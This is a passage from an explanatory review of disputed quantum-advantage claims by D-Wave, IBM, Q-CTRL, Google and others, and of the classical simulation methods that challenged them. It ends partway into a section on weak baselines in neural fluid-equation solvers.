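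If simulating a cube requires a bond dimension of 10, simulating one with sides twice as long requires a bond dimension of about 10^4, because its boundary is four times as large. Computing time grows as Nχ³, where N is the number of spins and χ is the bond dimension, so the larger cube takes about 8 billion times as long to simulate with eight times as many spins.

*Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (King, Nocera and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Science* paper, explains the runtime estimate. The team ran matrix product state simulations of small magnets on Summit and Frontier, found the bond dimension that matched the annealer's error at each size, and extrapolated to larger magnets. They assumed that the work would divide perfectly among Frontier's processors, which favors the classical side. The preprint's estimate was millions of years, and the published paper's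 was nearly a million.

They also tried a tensor network shaped like the magnet and neural networks that represent the quantum state. The tensor network easily beat the annealer on 2-nanosecond runs, but on an 8 × 8 sheet at 20 nanoseconds its error stayed above the annealer's, and raising the bond dimension barely helped. The neural networks were accurate only for the shortest runs and smallest magnets. Neither approach gave a reliable trend to extrapolate, so the million-year estimate applies to only one method, which has a known weakness in three dimensions.

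### Belief propagation on a tensor network

In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025) returned to the network shaped like the magnet. D-Wave's team had put its computing effort into making each update accurate, and the computation required rose quickly. Tindall's group used an update that needed very little computation, which allowed a much larger bond dimension, and saved the careful calculation for reading out the correlations at the end. Their update relies on belief propagation, an algorithm from the 1980s. Luchnikov, Tiunov and colleagues (2024) had already used it for annealing on tree-like lattices in *Large-scale quantum annealing simulation with tensor networks and belief propagation*.

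To read a correlation from a tensor network, a program has to join the network to a mirror image of itself and contract the result. In a large lattice full of loops, the exact contraction is out of reach. Belief propagation replaces it with small local calculations:

1. The program assigns each link two messages, one in each direction. A message is a small array that summarizes everything on the far side of the link.
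2. To compute the message from site A to site B, the program contracts A's array with the messages arriving at A from all its other neighbors.
3. It repeats this for every link until the messages stop changing.
4. To read out a spin, it contracts that spin's array with the incoming messages and ignores the rest of the network.

Belief propagation is exact on a tree, which has no loops, because removing one site leaves separate branches and each message summarizes one branch. On a lattice, the branches reconnect elsewhere, but the method still treats the incoming messages as independent, which causes the error.

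An invented ring of identical arrays shows how large the error can be. Each array is a table with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). A message that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.75, 0.25), then (0.625, 0.375), and settles at (0.5, 0.5). With the settled messages, belief propagation gives 1 for the contracted ring, whatever its length. The exact value for n arrays is 1 + 0.5^n, where 0.5 is the factor by which correlations shrink from one array to the next. This is 1.125 for three arrays and 1.0002 for twelve. If correlations shrank by a factor of only 0.9, the exact value for four arrays would be about 1.66. The error is therefore largest when loops are short and correlations are long-range, and slower quenches produce longer-range correlations.

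Loop corrections put the missing part back. On each link, the program separates the part that the messages describe from the remainder. The exact contraction is a sum with one term for every way of choosing between these two parts on each link. Choosing the message part everywhere gives the plain belief propagation answer. A term is zero if any site touches exactly one remainder link, so any remainder links in a nonzero term form closed loops. In the ring, only two of the 2^n terms are nonzero, the 1 and the 0.5^n. A large lattice has too many loops to add up, so the program includes only those up to a maximum size, such as six or eight links. This works as long as the contributions of larger loops shrink quickly.

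Trimming causes a separate error. The simulation advances in steps of 0.01 nanoseconds, so a 7-nanosecond run takes 700 steps. Each step enlarges the links, and the program trims them back to a fixed bond dimension, using the messages to determine what to drop. The loop corrections come at the end and cannot restore what the trimming removed.

On the cylinder, Tindall and colleagues used larger messages, each a matrix product state covering a whole column of spins. This keeps the correlations within a column and neglects only those that run all the way around the cylinder. The resulting error falls exponentially as the cylinder gets wider.

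### Results by lattice

Tindall and colleagues used the same 20 random magnets per size as D-Wave, all with high-precision couplings, and compared errors at 7 and 20 nanoseconds.

| Lattice | D-Wave's largest magnet | Classical error where the true values are known | Larger classical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (cylinder) | 324 spins | Below the annealer's, up to 64 spins | Scaling test up to 324 spins |
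| Diamond | 567 spins | Below the annealer's, up to 50 spins | Up to 900 spins |
| Cubic | 432 spins, later 3,367 | About equal to the annealer's, at 36 and 54 spins | None |
| Biclique | 96 spins | Not attempted | None |

Tindall and colleagues attribute the weaker cubic result to short loops. The small cubic magnets wrap around in one direction after three sites, which creates loops of three links. They predicted that the error would fall in larger cubes, where the shortest loop has four links.

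The researchers had no true values for larger diamond lattices, so they checked the simulation against itself. On a 192-spin magnet at 7 nanoseconds, they compared all 18,336 correlations at two high-accuracy settings and found a difference of about 2%. In runs of up to 15 nanoseconds with as many as 900 spins, the trimming error and the effect of the smallest loops both leveled off beyond about 100 spins. A fixed bond dimension should therefore be enough at any size, in which case computing time grows only in proportion to the number of spins. These tests would miss an error common to both settings, but the good results on small diamond magnets make a large one unlikely.

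Their scaling exponent for the cylinder was about 2.75, which agrees with D-Wave's 2.67 ± 0.29. For the diamond lattice, they took the exponent from earlier work and showed that their results fit it, a weaker test than measuring it.

### A second classical method

Mauron and Carleo (2025), in *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, used time-dependent variational Monte Carlo instead of tensor networks. They wrote the quantum state as a formula with adjustable weights for every pair of spins and for groups of four. At each time step, their program sampled spin arrangements from the formula and adjusted the weights so that the state followed the equations of quantum mechanics as closely as possible. Entanglement does not directly limit this method, and the computing time grew only as N³ for N spins.

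They simulated diamond lattices of up to 128 spins at 7 nanoseconds in a few days on at most four GPUs, with an estimated error below 7%. They estimate that matrix product states would need 150 years on the entire Frontier supercomputer to simulate the largest of these. They had no reference values above 50 spins, so they inferred the error from an internal measure of accuracy, using a straight line fitted to smaller systems. They concede that the annealer is still faster if one accepts its lower accuracy.

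### D-Wave's reply

In April 2025, King, Nocera and colleagues published a *Comment on* the Flatiron preprint that also answers Mauron and Carleo. They accept that both groups improved on the best classical methods and that some of Tindall's errors are lower than the annealer's. They add that they never claimed two-dimensional magnets were beyond classical reach. Their main objection is that the hardest parts of the experiment remain untouched:

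- Nobody simulated the biclique, where methods that rely on local structure do not work.
- The cubic simulations stopped at 54 spins. D-Wave had reached 432, and has since run 3,367 on a newer processor.
- The annealer's runs lasted up to 40 nanoseconds, and the classical ones at most 20.
- Neither group tried the low-precision couplings.
- Tindall's group calculated correlations between pairs of spins, but not complete arrangements or the four-spin averages in the Binder cumulant.

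In response to Mauron and Carleo, D-Wave's researchers point out that the diamond lattice at 7 nanoseconds is the easiest three-dimensional case, and that a curve would fit the error data as well as a straight line does.

D-Wave's researchers then tested belief propagation themselves. *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor* (Nocera, Raymond and colleagues, 2025) used the annealer's output as a reference for cubic magnets of 128 spins, which are too large for accurate matrix product states. The annealer's errors are nearly independent of the classical ones, so the squares of the two errors add up to the square of the disagreement. If the two methods disagree by 13% and the annealer's own error is 5%, the classical error is 12%, because 0.13² − 0.05² = 0.12². This assumes that the annealer's error stays the same as the magnet grows. The researchers confirmed the formula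 at 54 spins, where the true values are known.

The error did not fall for larger cubes, although Tindall's group had predicted it would. From 54 to 128 spins, it stayed level for high-precision couplings at 20 nanoseconds and rose for low-precision ones. As runs got longer, belief propagation's accuracy worsened much faster than the annealer's. In the most strongly correlated cases, its correlations were worse than those from random sampling, and the loop corrections sometimes increased the error. The May 2026 revision of Tindall's paper still contains the prediction but doesn't include a run on a larger cube.

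*Science* published the Flatiron work on May 21, 2026. The foundation that funds the institute announced it under the title *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions*. D-Wave (2026) responded five days later with a statement headed "D-Wave's Quantum Supremacy Result Stands". The statement describes the large diamond lattices as the only major addition since the preprint and repeats the objections from 2025.

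### What falls and what stands

The million-year figure no longer holds as a general estimate of how long a classical computer would need to simulate these magnets. Two unrelated methods can simulate diamond lattices with high-precision couplings on ordinary hardware. D-Wave's team can fairly reply that it published no such estimate for 7-nanosecond runs because it thought their correlations were too short-ranged to be a safe test. But Tindall's simulations also beat the annealer on 50-spin diamonds at 20 nanoseconds, and their larger runs show no sign of a sudden rise in the computation required.

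The objection about size is now much weaker for the diamond lattice, where the classical runs have simulated magnets larger than D-Wave's largest. It still holds for the cubic lattice, where the classical method matched the annealer only on tiny magnets and fell short in the one test at a larger size.

For long runs and low-precision couplings, D-Wave has evidence that Tindall's method fails, not just a lack of attempts. However, that evidence comes from an interested party running a rival's method. Nocera and colleagues used the bond dimensions that Tindall's group had chosen for easier cases. They also tried larger ones and found diminishing returns, and the ring example gives a reason to expect the method to struggle when correlations reach far. A different classical method might still do better.

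The missing observables are a gap, but D-Wave's team exaggerates the computing time needed to fill it. The team calculated that the Binder cumulant for 300 of its largest magnets would take hundreds of thousands of processor-years, based on 15.5 seconds per pair correlation. This assumes that the program computes every four-spin average separately. The annealer estimates the cumulant from samples, and a classical program could do the same if it could draw good samples. The team concedes in its comment that sampling might be faster, but nobody has yet shown that belief propagation can produce good enough samples for these three-dimensional magnets.

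The biclique is D-Wave's strongest case. In Science News' *A quantum computing milestone is immediately challenged by a supercomputer*, Daniel Lidar said that simulating it would take an entirely different classical approach. Lidar, a physicist at the University of Southern California, works with a D-Wave machine but took part in neither study. Physics World's *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, from August 2026, still lists only cylinder, diamond and cubic results for the Flatiron method. In October 2026, Quantum Frontiers' *Even sampling from a quantum spin glass* described a classical way to sample one quantum spin glass, but at thermal equilibrium and not after a quench. However, the biclique does little to support D-Wave's claim about materials, because it is not the structure of any real magnet and its suggested use is in AI.

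Beating the annealer on some tasks in a family may or may not refute a claim about that family, depending on how the claim is worded. The preprint's abstract ended with the claim that "quantum annealers can answer questions of practical importance that classical computers cannot". A single such question is enough to make that true, so beating the annealer on two lattices does not refute it. The published version was more cautious, saying only that the questions "may remain out of reach for classical computation", as quoted by BIV, a Vancouver business publication. The diamond result alone would, however, refute a claim that annealers win on three-dimensional spin glasses in general.

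D-Wave's team demands that a rival match the annealer on every model and reproduce the scaling at the largest sizes. That is the right standard for showing that classical methods can handle the whole experiment, but it also lets the company keep the same supremacy claim while the set of problems supporting it shrinks. The team also says in its comment that lattices that defeat Tindall's methods would be easy to design, so it could always add a new hard problem to the set. Making a separate claim for each lattice, coupling type and run time would avoid this. The claim for diamond lattices with high-precision couplings at 7 nanoseconds would then no longer hold. The claim for large cubic lattices with low-precision couplings would still hold, based on D-Wave's own tests, and so would the biclique claim, because no classical method has yet challenged it.

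## Quantum speedups published for others to challenge

Nobody has proved that D-Wave's biclique problem has no fast classical method, and most other claimed quantum speedups lack such a proof too. Without one, a speedup is only relative to the best known classical method, and the team that built the quantum computer has little reason to look for a better one. Outsiders have more reason to look, and they had their first major success in 2018, against an algorithm that nobody had run on a quantum computer.

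### Tang's algorithm for recommendations

In 2016 Kerenidis and Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products. Its input is a table of m users by n products, where a large entry means that the user likes the product. Users tend to fall into a few types, so a table built from only k basic patterns of taste comes close to the real one. As *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) explains, the algorithm's running time grows as log(mn) times a fixed power of k. For a million users and a million products, log₂(mn) is only about 40. The best classical algorithms then known took time that grew with m and n, so the speedup was exponential.

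Ewin Tang tried and failed to prove that no classical algorithm could do as well. The attempt led to Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018), which gives a classical algorithm whose running time also grows as log(mn) times a power of k.

The quantum algorithm has to turn rows of the table into quantum states. It can do this quickly only because the data already sit in a special tree-shaped structure. Tang noticed that the same tree lets a classical program pick an entry at random with a probability proportional to its square. From the list (3, 4), for example, it picks the first entry with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. This is enough to make a recommendation:

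1. The program samples a small number of rows, favoring those with large entries, and works out the main patterns of taste from them.
2. It estimates from more samples how strongly each pattern appears in the user's row.
3. It combines the patterns in those proportions and samples a product from the result, without ever writing out a full row.

The exponential speedup therefore came from an unequal comparison, in which only the quantum algorithm had the tree. When both algorithms have it, the speedup is polynomial, though the quantum algorithm is still much faster in theory. Tang's first bound on the classical running time grew roughly as k¹², which is a trillion for k = 10, and Tang considered the classical algorithm infeasible in practice.

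Later work narrowed the gap for related problems such as solving linear equations. For these problems, a quantum computer needs about ρ lookups in the data, and the best classical algorithms of Tang's type need about ρ⁴. Here ρ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, divided by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For ρ = 100, ignoring constants, this means 100 lookups against 100 million. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, proved that in the worst case no classical algorithm with the same access to the data can do much better than ρ⁴. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof. The proof counts lookups instead of running time and does not include the time needed to load the data.

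### IBM's 127-qubit experiment and sparse Pauli dynamics

In June 2023 IBM published results from its 127-qubit Eagle chip as evidence that noisy quantum computers were already useful. The chip simulated a magnet that a field kicks repeatedly. In each step, every qubit rotates by an angle θ and then interacts with its neighbors. IBM's researchers ran up to 20 steps, measured averages such as the magnetization, and reduced the effect of noise by extrapolating to zero noise. They compared the results with two classical methods, matrix product states and another kind of tensor network, which gave inaccurate answers.

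These baselines were weak. They were inaccurate even at angles where every gate was a Clifford gate, a type that classical computers can simulate easily by other means.

Tindall's group, which later challenged D-Wave, reproduced the results before the end of the month with a tensor network laid out like the chip. Two days later, Begušić and Chan reproduced them on one core of a laptop, using a method they named sparse Pauli dynamics (*Fast classical simulation of evidence for the utility of quantum computing*, 2023).

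The method never stores the quantum state. It starts from the quantity being measured and follows it backward through the circuit as a sum of Pauli strings. A Pauli string gives each qubit one of four operators: X, Y, Z or I, which does nothing. Each rotation gate has its own Pauli string P and an angle θ. When the program reaches a gate, it checks every string σ in the sum. If σ and P commute, which means that their order makes no difference, σ stays the same. Otherwise it splits in two:

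σ → cos(θ) σ + i sin(θ) Pσ

Suppose a circuit rotates one qubit about X by 0.2 radians and then measures Z. The program replaces Z with 0.98 Z + 0.20 Y, then evaluates each string in the circuit's starting state, where every qubit is 0. Strings made only of Z and I count as 1 and all others count as 0, so the average is 0.98.

A Clifford rotation turns by a multiple of 90 degrees, so either the sine or the cosine is zero and the string doesn't split. At other angles, each gate can double the number of strings. To limit that growth, the program gives each string an order, the smallest number of sine terms needed to reach it, and discards strings above a maximum order. Begušić and Chan used maximum orders of 6 and 10. At 0.2 radians, six sines multiply to about 0.00006, so dropping such terms loses little accuracy. The worst case is 45 degrees, where six sines multiply to 0.125. Larger angles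 are no worse, because the program can separate out a 90-degree Clifford rotation first.

Each data point took one to two minutes on the laptop. IBM had reported 4 hours and 9.5 hours for its two hardest experiments. Even without classical processing, the second would have taken the chip an estimated five minutes. The laptop's answers were not exact, but they generally fell within the experiment's error bars and were far more accurate than those from IBM's matrix product states. The two hardest experiments had no exact values for comparison, and Begušić and Chan wrote that the accuracy needed further study.

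The computation required by sparse Pauli dynamics depends only on how many gates are far from Clifford, whereas matrix product states require more as entanglement grows. IBM's baselines were therefore little guide to how hard the circuits were for other methods.

### Q-CTRL's 3,000-fold speedup

In May 2026 the quantum software company Q-CTRL claimed a 3,000-fold speedup in simulating the Fermi-Hubbard model, which describes electrons that hop between sites and interact when two share a site. Hartnett, Najafi and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models*, used 120 qubits of an IBM processor to simulate a chain of 60 sites. The electrons began with alternating spins and evolved for six units of time, each roughly the time an electron takes to hop.

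The quantum processor needed 166 seconds. The classical baseline, a matrix product state with a bond dimension of 4,096, took more than 160 hours on 32 virtual processor cores. Its results agreed with the quantum results to within about 1% up to time 5.2. After that the two diverged, and nobody knew which was right.

Q-CTRL's researchers had made some effort to strengthen the baseline by consulting the developers of ITensor, the software package they used, and by doubling the number of cores, which barely helped. But TeNPy, another public package, took only 23 hours on the same hardware. Their revised paper includes this result, which cuts the speedup to about 500-fold.

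On June 3, researchers at the company Multiverse Computing posted a much faster version of the same method. *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard Quench Dynamics* (Rausch, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported that the quantum processor's lead had fallen to a factor of about 36. In August, Chan's group, which had also challenged IBM in 2023, eliminated the remaining lead in *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (Ouyang, Chi and Chan, 2026).

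| Classical simulation | Bond dimension | Hardware | Time | Time divided by 166 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues, ITensor | 4,096 | 32 virtual cores | Over 160 h | Over 3,000 |
| Hartnett and colleagues, TeNPy | 4,096 | 32 virtual cores | 23 h | 500 |
| Rausch and colleagues, same symmetry | 4,096 | 1 GPU | 3 h 27 min | 75 |
| Rausch and colleagues, larger symmetry | 4,880 | 1 GPU | 1 h 40 min | 36 |
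| Rausch and colleagues, larger symmetry | 30,000 | 1 GPU | 4 h 6 min | 89 |
| Rausch and colleagues, larger symmetry | 62,000 | 4 GPUs | 5 h 21 min | 116 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 32, in a different network | 1 GPU | 54 min | 20 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, estimated | 32, in a different network | Up to 120 GPUs | 161 s | 0.97 |

Most of the June improvement came from moving to a GPU and changing how the program updates and trims the network. Together these changes made the program about 46 times faster than ITensor. Another factor of two came from lower-precision arithmetic and a symmetry of the model that lets the program store one number for a group of related ones.

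The figure of 36 compares runs with similar bond dimensions, but a simulation with a bond dimension of 4,880 is still inaccurate near the end of the run. Rausch and colleagues needed a bond dimension of about 30,000 for results to converge up to time 6, and at that setting the quantum processor was 89 times faster. But the quantum time of 166 seconds excludes the extra runs that Q-CTRL used to correct for errors. Including them raises the quantum time to 265 seconds and lowers the ratio to about 56.

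The converged simulation also showed that the quantum results were accurate up to time 6. In their reply, Hartnett and colleagues accept the factor of 36 and welcome the confirmation, but add that the classical result required new tools. That is a fair defense of their choice of baseline, because no public package at the time combined GPUs with the symmetries they needed. It does not justify the factor of 3,000, which measured the speed of one package on ordinary processors.

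Ouyang and colleagues calculated only the 7,260 averages that Q-CTRL had reported, such as the number of electrons at a site or the correlation between two sites, whereas a matrix product state simulation calculates the whole quantum state. They contracted the network along the chain instead of forward in time. In that direction, a bond dimension of 32 was enough to match the processor's accuracy on three test quantities, and the program could reuse most of the work from one average to the next. Q-CTRL's researchers had considered calculating the averages separately, but their best method took about 1,000 seconds for each one, and running them all at once would have needed tens of thousands of cores.

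The 161 seconds is an estimate based on the longest of the 120 independent jobs, which the group timed on one GPU. Renting the GPUs would cost about $30. The quantum processor still does more in its 166 seconds, because its samples can also provide quantities that nobody listed in advance, but it no longer has a speedup for the averages that Q-CTRL reported.

### Google's Quantum Echoes

In October 2025 Google announced Quantum Echoes, an experiment on its Willow chip. It measures an out-of-time-order correlator, or OTOC, a number that describes how information spreads through a quantum system. Scientific American's *Google Explores Quantum Chaos on Its Most Powerful Quantum Computer Chip* compares the procedure to scrambling a Rubik's cube, adding one twist, and reversing the original moves. The pieces still out of place show how far the effect of the twist has spread. Willow ran the procedure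 twice in a row to measure a second-order OTOC. The repetition weakens the signal but makes it much harder for a classical computer to calculate.

The hardest circuits used 65 qubits. According to *Quantum Advantage*, each took 2.1 hours on Willow, and Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long.

Google's researchers tried to refute the claim themselves before publishing it. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026), a follow-up by Google authors, says the attempts included exact tensor-network contraction adapted to the experiment and a new family of Monte Carlo methods, which estimate the answer from random samples. One Monte Carlo method efficiently reproduced the ordinary OTOC on up to 40 qubits, and the researchers expect it to work on up to 95 with a lot of computing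 power. None of the methods they tried could feasibly reproduce the second-order OTOC on 65 qubits, and the 13,000-fold claim covers only that version.

The journal's three referees still disagreed about how far Google had shown a quantum advantage. The follow-up then tested belief propagation, which had worked on some of D-Wave's magnets, and concluded that it was not feasible here either. In November, *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) solved an easier problem, the first-order OTOC on a one-dimensional chain. Google's claim is about the second-order OTOC on Willow's two-dimensional grid of qubits, so it appears to still stand. But the main attempts to refute it have come from Google itself, and in D-Wave's case outsiders later found much stronger classical simulations than the company's own.

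### How the Quantum Advantage Tracker works

In November 2025 IBM, the Flatiron Institute and the startups Algorithmiq and BlueQubit helped launch the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website where anyone can post a quantum or classical result for a published circuit. For experiments that estimate a measurable quantity, its *Advantage trackers* page lists the circuit, method, value, running time and hardware. Validating these results also requires error bars backed by a mathematical proof. Classical teams challenge a quantum result by running their own method on the same circuit and adding a row to the page's table.

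In May 2026, none of the 14 entries in that table had error bars. For the largest circuit, with 70 qubits, IBM's chip gave 0.673 in 4,410 seconds. A Monte Carlo program on an Apple M1 Max computer gave 0.614 in 1,890 seconds, and belief propagation gave 0.874, or 0.952 after rescaling. The Apple computer was faster than the quantum chip, but without error bars nobody can tell which answer is closest to the true value. For the smallest circuit, which is easier, every method gave a value between 0.808 and 0.824.

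IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* article describes an exchange with a clearer result. BlueQubit built "peaked" circuits, which look random but produce one string of bits far more often than any other. The designer knows that string in advance, so anyone can check an answer. In October 2025 BlueQubit reported that a Quantinuum quantum computer had found the string in about two hours. BlueQubit extrapolated that its own classical method would need 3.2 million years.

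In November, BlueQubit and IBM ran versions with about 4,000 two-qubit gates on an IBM chip, and the chip began to outpace BlueQubit's classical methods. Within days, IBM's researchers had a classical method that was faster than both. In December, a better-calibrated chip solved circuits with 5,000 gates in under 12 minutes, while BlueQubit's classical methods would have taken an estimated four months. By February 2026, about four months after the claim of 3.2 million years, new classical methods solved BlueQubit's circuits in anywhere from a few seconds to an hour, faster than either quantum computer.

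### IBM's three claims of July 2026

On July 30, 2026, IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* announced three more experiments. Jay Gambetta, director of IBM Research, said the field was "now firmly in the quantum advantage era". All three papers try to show that a quantum result is trustworthy when no classical computer can check it.

**Doped Clifford sampling.** IBM and the University of Chicago ran a variant of Google's random circuit sampling, described in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel et al., 2026). The researchers start with a Clifford-gate circuit, whose fidelity is easy to measure. Extra qubits check for errors during each run, and the researchers discard any run in which a check finds one. They then add T gates, which are not Clifford gates and make the circuit hard to simulate, but only where these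 gates don't disturb the checks. The fidelity of the easy circuit therefore gives a lower bound for the hard one.

The announced circuit had 70 qubits in a line and 468 T gates. It produced 2,051 samples in 16.1 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.284. Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 sampled strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs. They contracted the network from one end of the line to the other, as Ouyang and colleagues did with the electron chain, so the amount of computation depended on the circuit's depth and not on the number of T gates. This calculation did not generate new samples, but Manabe and colleagues estimate that matching IBM's samples classically at their certified fidelity would take 10.6 minutes.

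The experimenters then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which defeats this shortcut. The new circuit had 64 qubits and 314 T gates, and produced 1,389 samples in 870 seconds with a fidelity of at least 0.349. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) responded in November with *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*. They generated the same number of samples in 864 seconds on eight GPUs, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. For each sample, their program sets 44 of the 64 bits by coin flips and calculates the other 20 from the circuit. This works because the state is so scrambled that all values of the 44 bits are almost equally likely. The researchers checked this on 64 samples chosen before the run.

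Qiu and colleagues also matched an earlier 70-qubit circuit from the same project, which has no T gates but ends with a measurement that is hard to simulate. The experimenters had estimated that a classical computer would need up to 10²⁵ seconds. Qiu and colleagues' program took 1,265 seconds, compared with 1,950 for the chip. The qubits are so strongly entangled that half the output bits are exactly fair coin flips, so the program only has to calculate the other half. The same entanglement was the reason the estimated times for simulation with matrix product states were so high.

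Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness of the 64-qubit circuit to its error checks. Good checks leave few places for T gates early in the circuit, and only one of the circuit's 314 T gates was in the first 50 of its 73 layers. A late T gate can influence few other qubits before the measurement, so it adds little work for a classical simulation.

Within a week of this classical entry, the experimenters posted a third doped circuit with 35 T gates in the first half. To simulate it, Qiu and colleagues' method would need a table of 2⁶¹ numbers, and their program can handle about 2⁴⁰. Nobody had matched this circuit when they published. But it uses 7 checks instead of 12, and its certified fidelity is only 0.162. The advantage IBM announced in July is gone or nearly gone, and the current claim depends on a different circuit with a weaker guarantee.

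**Floquet dynamics.** The startup Qedma studied a magnet under repeated pulses with BlueQubit and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, in work similar to IBM's 2023 experiment. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026) reports oscillations in systems of 51 and 74 qubits that last longer than classical simulations can reliably follow. According to Ivezic's *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era." The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026), two sparse Pauli calculations kept about a trillion strings on 12,888 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, but their results began to diverge after about seven pulses.

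At 51 qubits, the quantum results match the classical data for about 11 pulses, after which the classical data no longer converge. Quantinuum's machines gave consistent values at selected later points, but after pulse 16 the IBM results depend on an extrapolation that can introduce bias.

**Operator Loschmidt echo.** Algorithmiq's experiment runs a system forward and then backward with a small change, and measures how much of the original signal returns. *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (2026) defines this quantity, which also appears in the tracker's May table. On 56 qubits, the classical methods disagreed with one another and with the quantum result. Algorithmiq's researchers repeated the quantum run under five noise settings and got answers within 0.03 of each other. This agreement shows that the result is stable, but it would not reveal an error common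 to all five runs. In its press release, IBM (2026) said that no classical method had reliably covered the full problem in eight months of open challenge.

No classical method appears to have matched the Floquet or echo claim since July. Both are also harder to refute than the sampling claim. Qiu and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of every string they produced, so nobody has to take their fidelity on trust. But a classical team that disagrees with Algorithmiq's result has no accepted true value to compare it with, and would first have to prove its own answer accurate.

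## Neural-network solvers for fluid equations

Researchers have often reported that neural networks simulate fluids hundreds or thousands of times faster than standard software. These claims are easier to check than IBM's quantum experiments, because a slow, careful calculation gives an accurate answer for comparison. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method and found that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

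### How grid-based and neural solvers work

A partial differential equation (PDE) links how a quantity changes over time to how it varies from place to place. A simple example is ∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0, where u is the amount of smoke at each point along a line and c is the speed of the wind carrying it. The Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the flow of liquids and gases, are much harder to solve, and for most flows nobody knows a formula for the solution.

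A standard solver divides space into cells and moves forward in short time steps. For the smoke, one simple rule is

new u_i = u_i − (cΔt/Δx) × (u_i − u_(i−1))

where Δx is the width of a cell and Δt the length of a step. Suppose the smoke moves half a cell per step and three neighboring cells start with 10, 0 and 0. After one step they hold 5, 5 and 0, and after two steps 2.5, 5 and 2.5. The smoke should have moved exactly one cell by then, giving 0, 10 and 0. The rule puts the cloud in the right place but smears it out. Smaller cells reduce the smearing. So do better rules, such as those that store a short curve in each cell instead of a single number.

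Shrinking the cells adds a lot of computation because the time step usually has to shrink too. In two dimensions, halving the cell width gives four times as many cells and twice as many steps, or eight times the work. A 256 × 256 grid therefore takes about 64 times as much work as a 64 × 64 grid.

A neural solver skips most of this work. Researchers run a standard solver many times and train a network on the results, until it can predict a later state of the fluid from a starting state in a single pass. Other designs keep the standard solver and use a network to do one part of the calculation, such as finding the pressure, or to correct the errors caused by a coarse grid.

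### The review and its two rules

McGreivy and Hakim, of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related PDE and compared its speed, or a proxy such as the number of grid points, with a standard method's. They searched the publications of 258 authors and the papers citing two influential papers, found 358 candidates and kept 82. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method, four reported that it did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

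They then judged the main claim of each of the 76 papers, usually the number in the abstract, by two rules:

1. Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
2. Compare with a numerical method that is efficient for that equation.

The equal-accuracy rule matters because a standard solver can always run faster on a coarser grid. If the network is less accurate than the solver that produced its training data, the comparison should time that solver on a grid coarse enough to match the network's accuracy. The rule about efficient methods matters because the best method for an equation can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one, and choosing it takes expertise that many machine-learning researchers lack.

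By the review's ratings, 42 papers broke the equal-accuracy rule and 25 used an inefficient method as the baseline, including seven that did both. Two more were doubtful, and 14 passed. One of the 14 used a network to calculate pressure for real-time computer graphics, and the network was 4.1 times as fast as the baseline at equal accuracy. The papers that passed tended to claim smaller gains than those that failed.

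The ratings involve judgment, but McGreivy and Hakim passed any paper they were unsure about. They also emailed every paper's authors. The 15 replies covered 23 papers, and six of the replies disagreed with the ratings. In response, McGreivy and Hakim changed six ratings and one replication result.

### A solver that beats itself

Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, give timings that show how running a simulator on a needlessly fine grid makes a competing method look better. They used OpenFOAM, a standard flow simulator, to calculate the air pressure on the surface of six car designs. OpenFOAM improves its answer over many iterations, so stopping early saves time, as does using a coarser grid. They measured each run's error against the longest run on the finest grid.

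| OpenFOAM run | Cells | Iterations | Cores | Time | Core-hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 22.4 million | 7,000 | 256 | 6,444 s | 458 | Defined as 0 |
| Fine grid, stopped early | 22.4 million | 2,000 | 256 | 1,860 s | 132 | 12.1% |
| Medium grid | 3.0 million | 1,000 | 32 | 922 s | 8.2 | 18.2% |
| Coarse grid | 0.44 million | 1,000 | 4 | 547 s | 0.6 | 25.9% |

Huang and Stuart's neural network had an error of 12.0% to 13.5% on this problem, so its fair opponent is the fine grid stopped early. Timing it against the reference run would multiply its speedup by 3.5 without any change to the network. (The match is approximate, because the network's errors come from a different set of reference simulations.)

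The inflation is much worse for a less accurate network. If its error were 26%, the fair comparison would be with OpenFOAM on the coarse grid, which uses about 750 times fewer core-hours than the reference run. A comparison that ignored accuracy would count that difference as a 750-fold improvement, even though both runs use the same solver.

### Replications with stronger baselines

McGreivy and Hakim reran the comparisons in ten papers, mostly highly cited ones about one- and two-dimensional problems in simple shapes. Three of the papers show different ways a baseline can be weak.

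| Neural method | Claimed result | Stronger baseline | Result with the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
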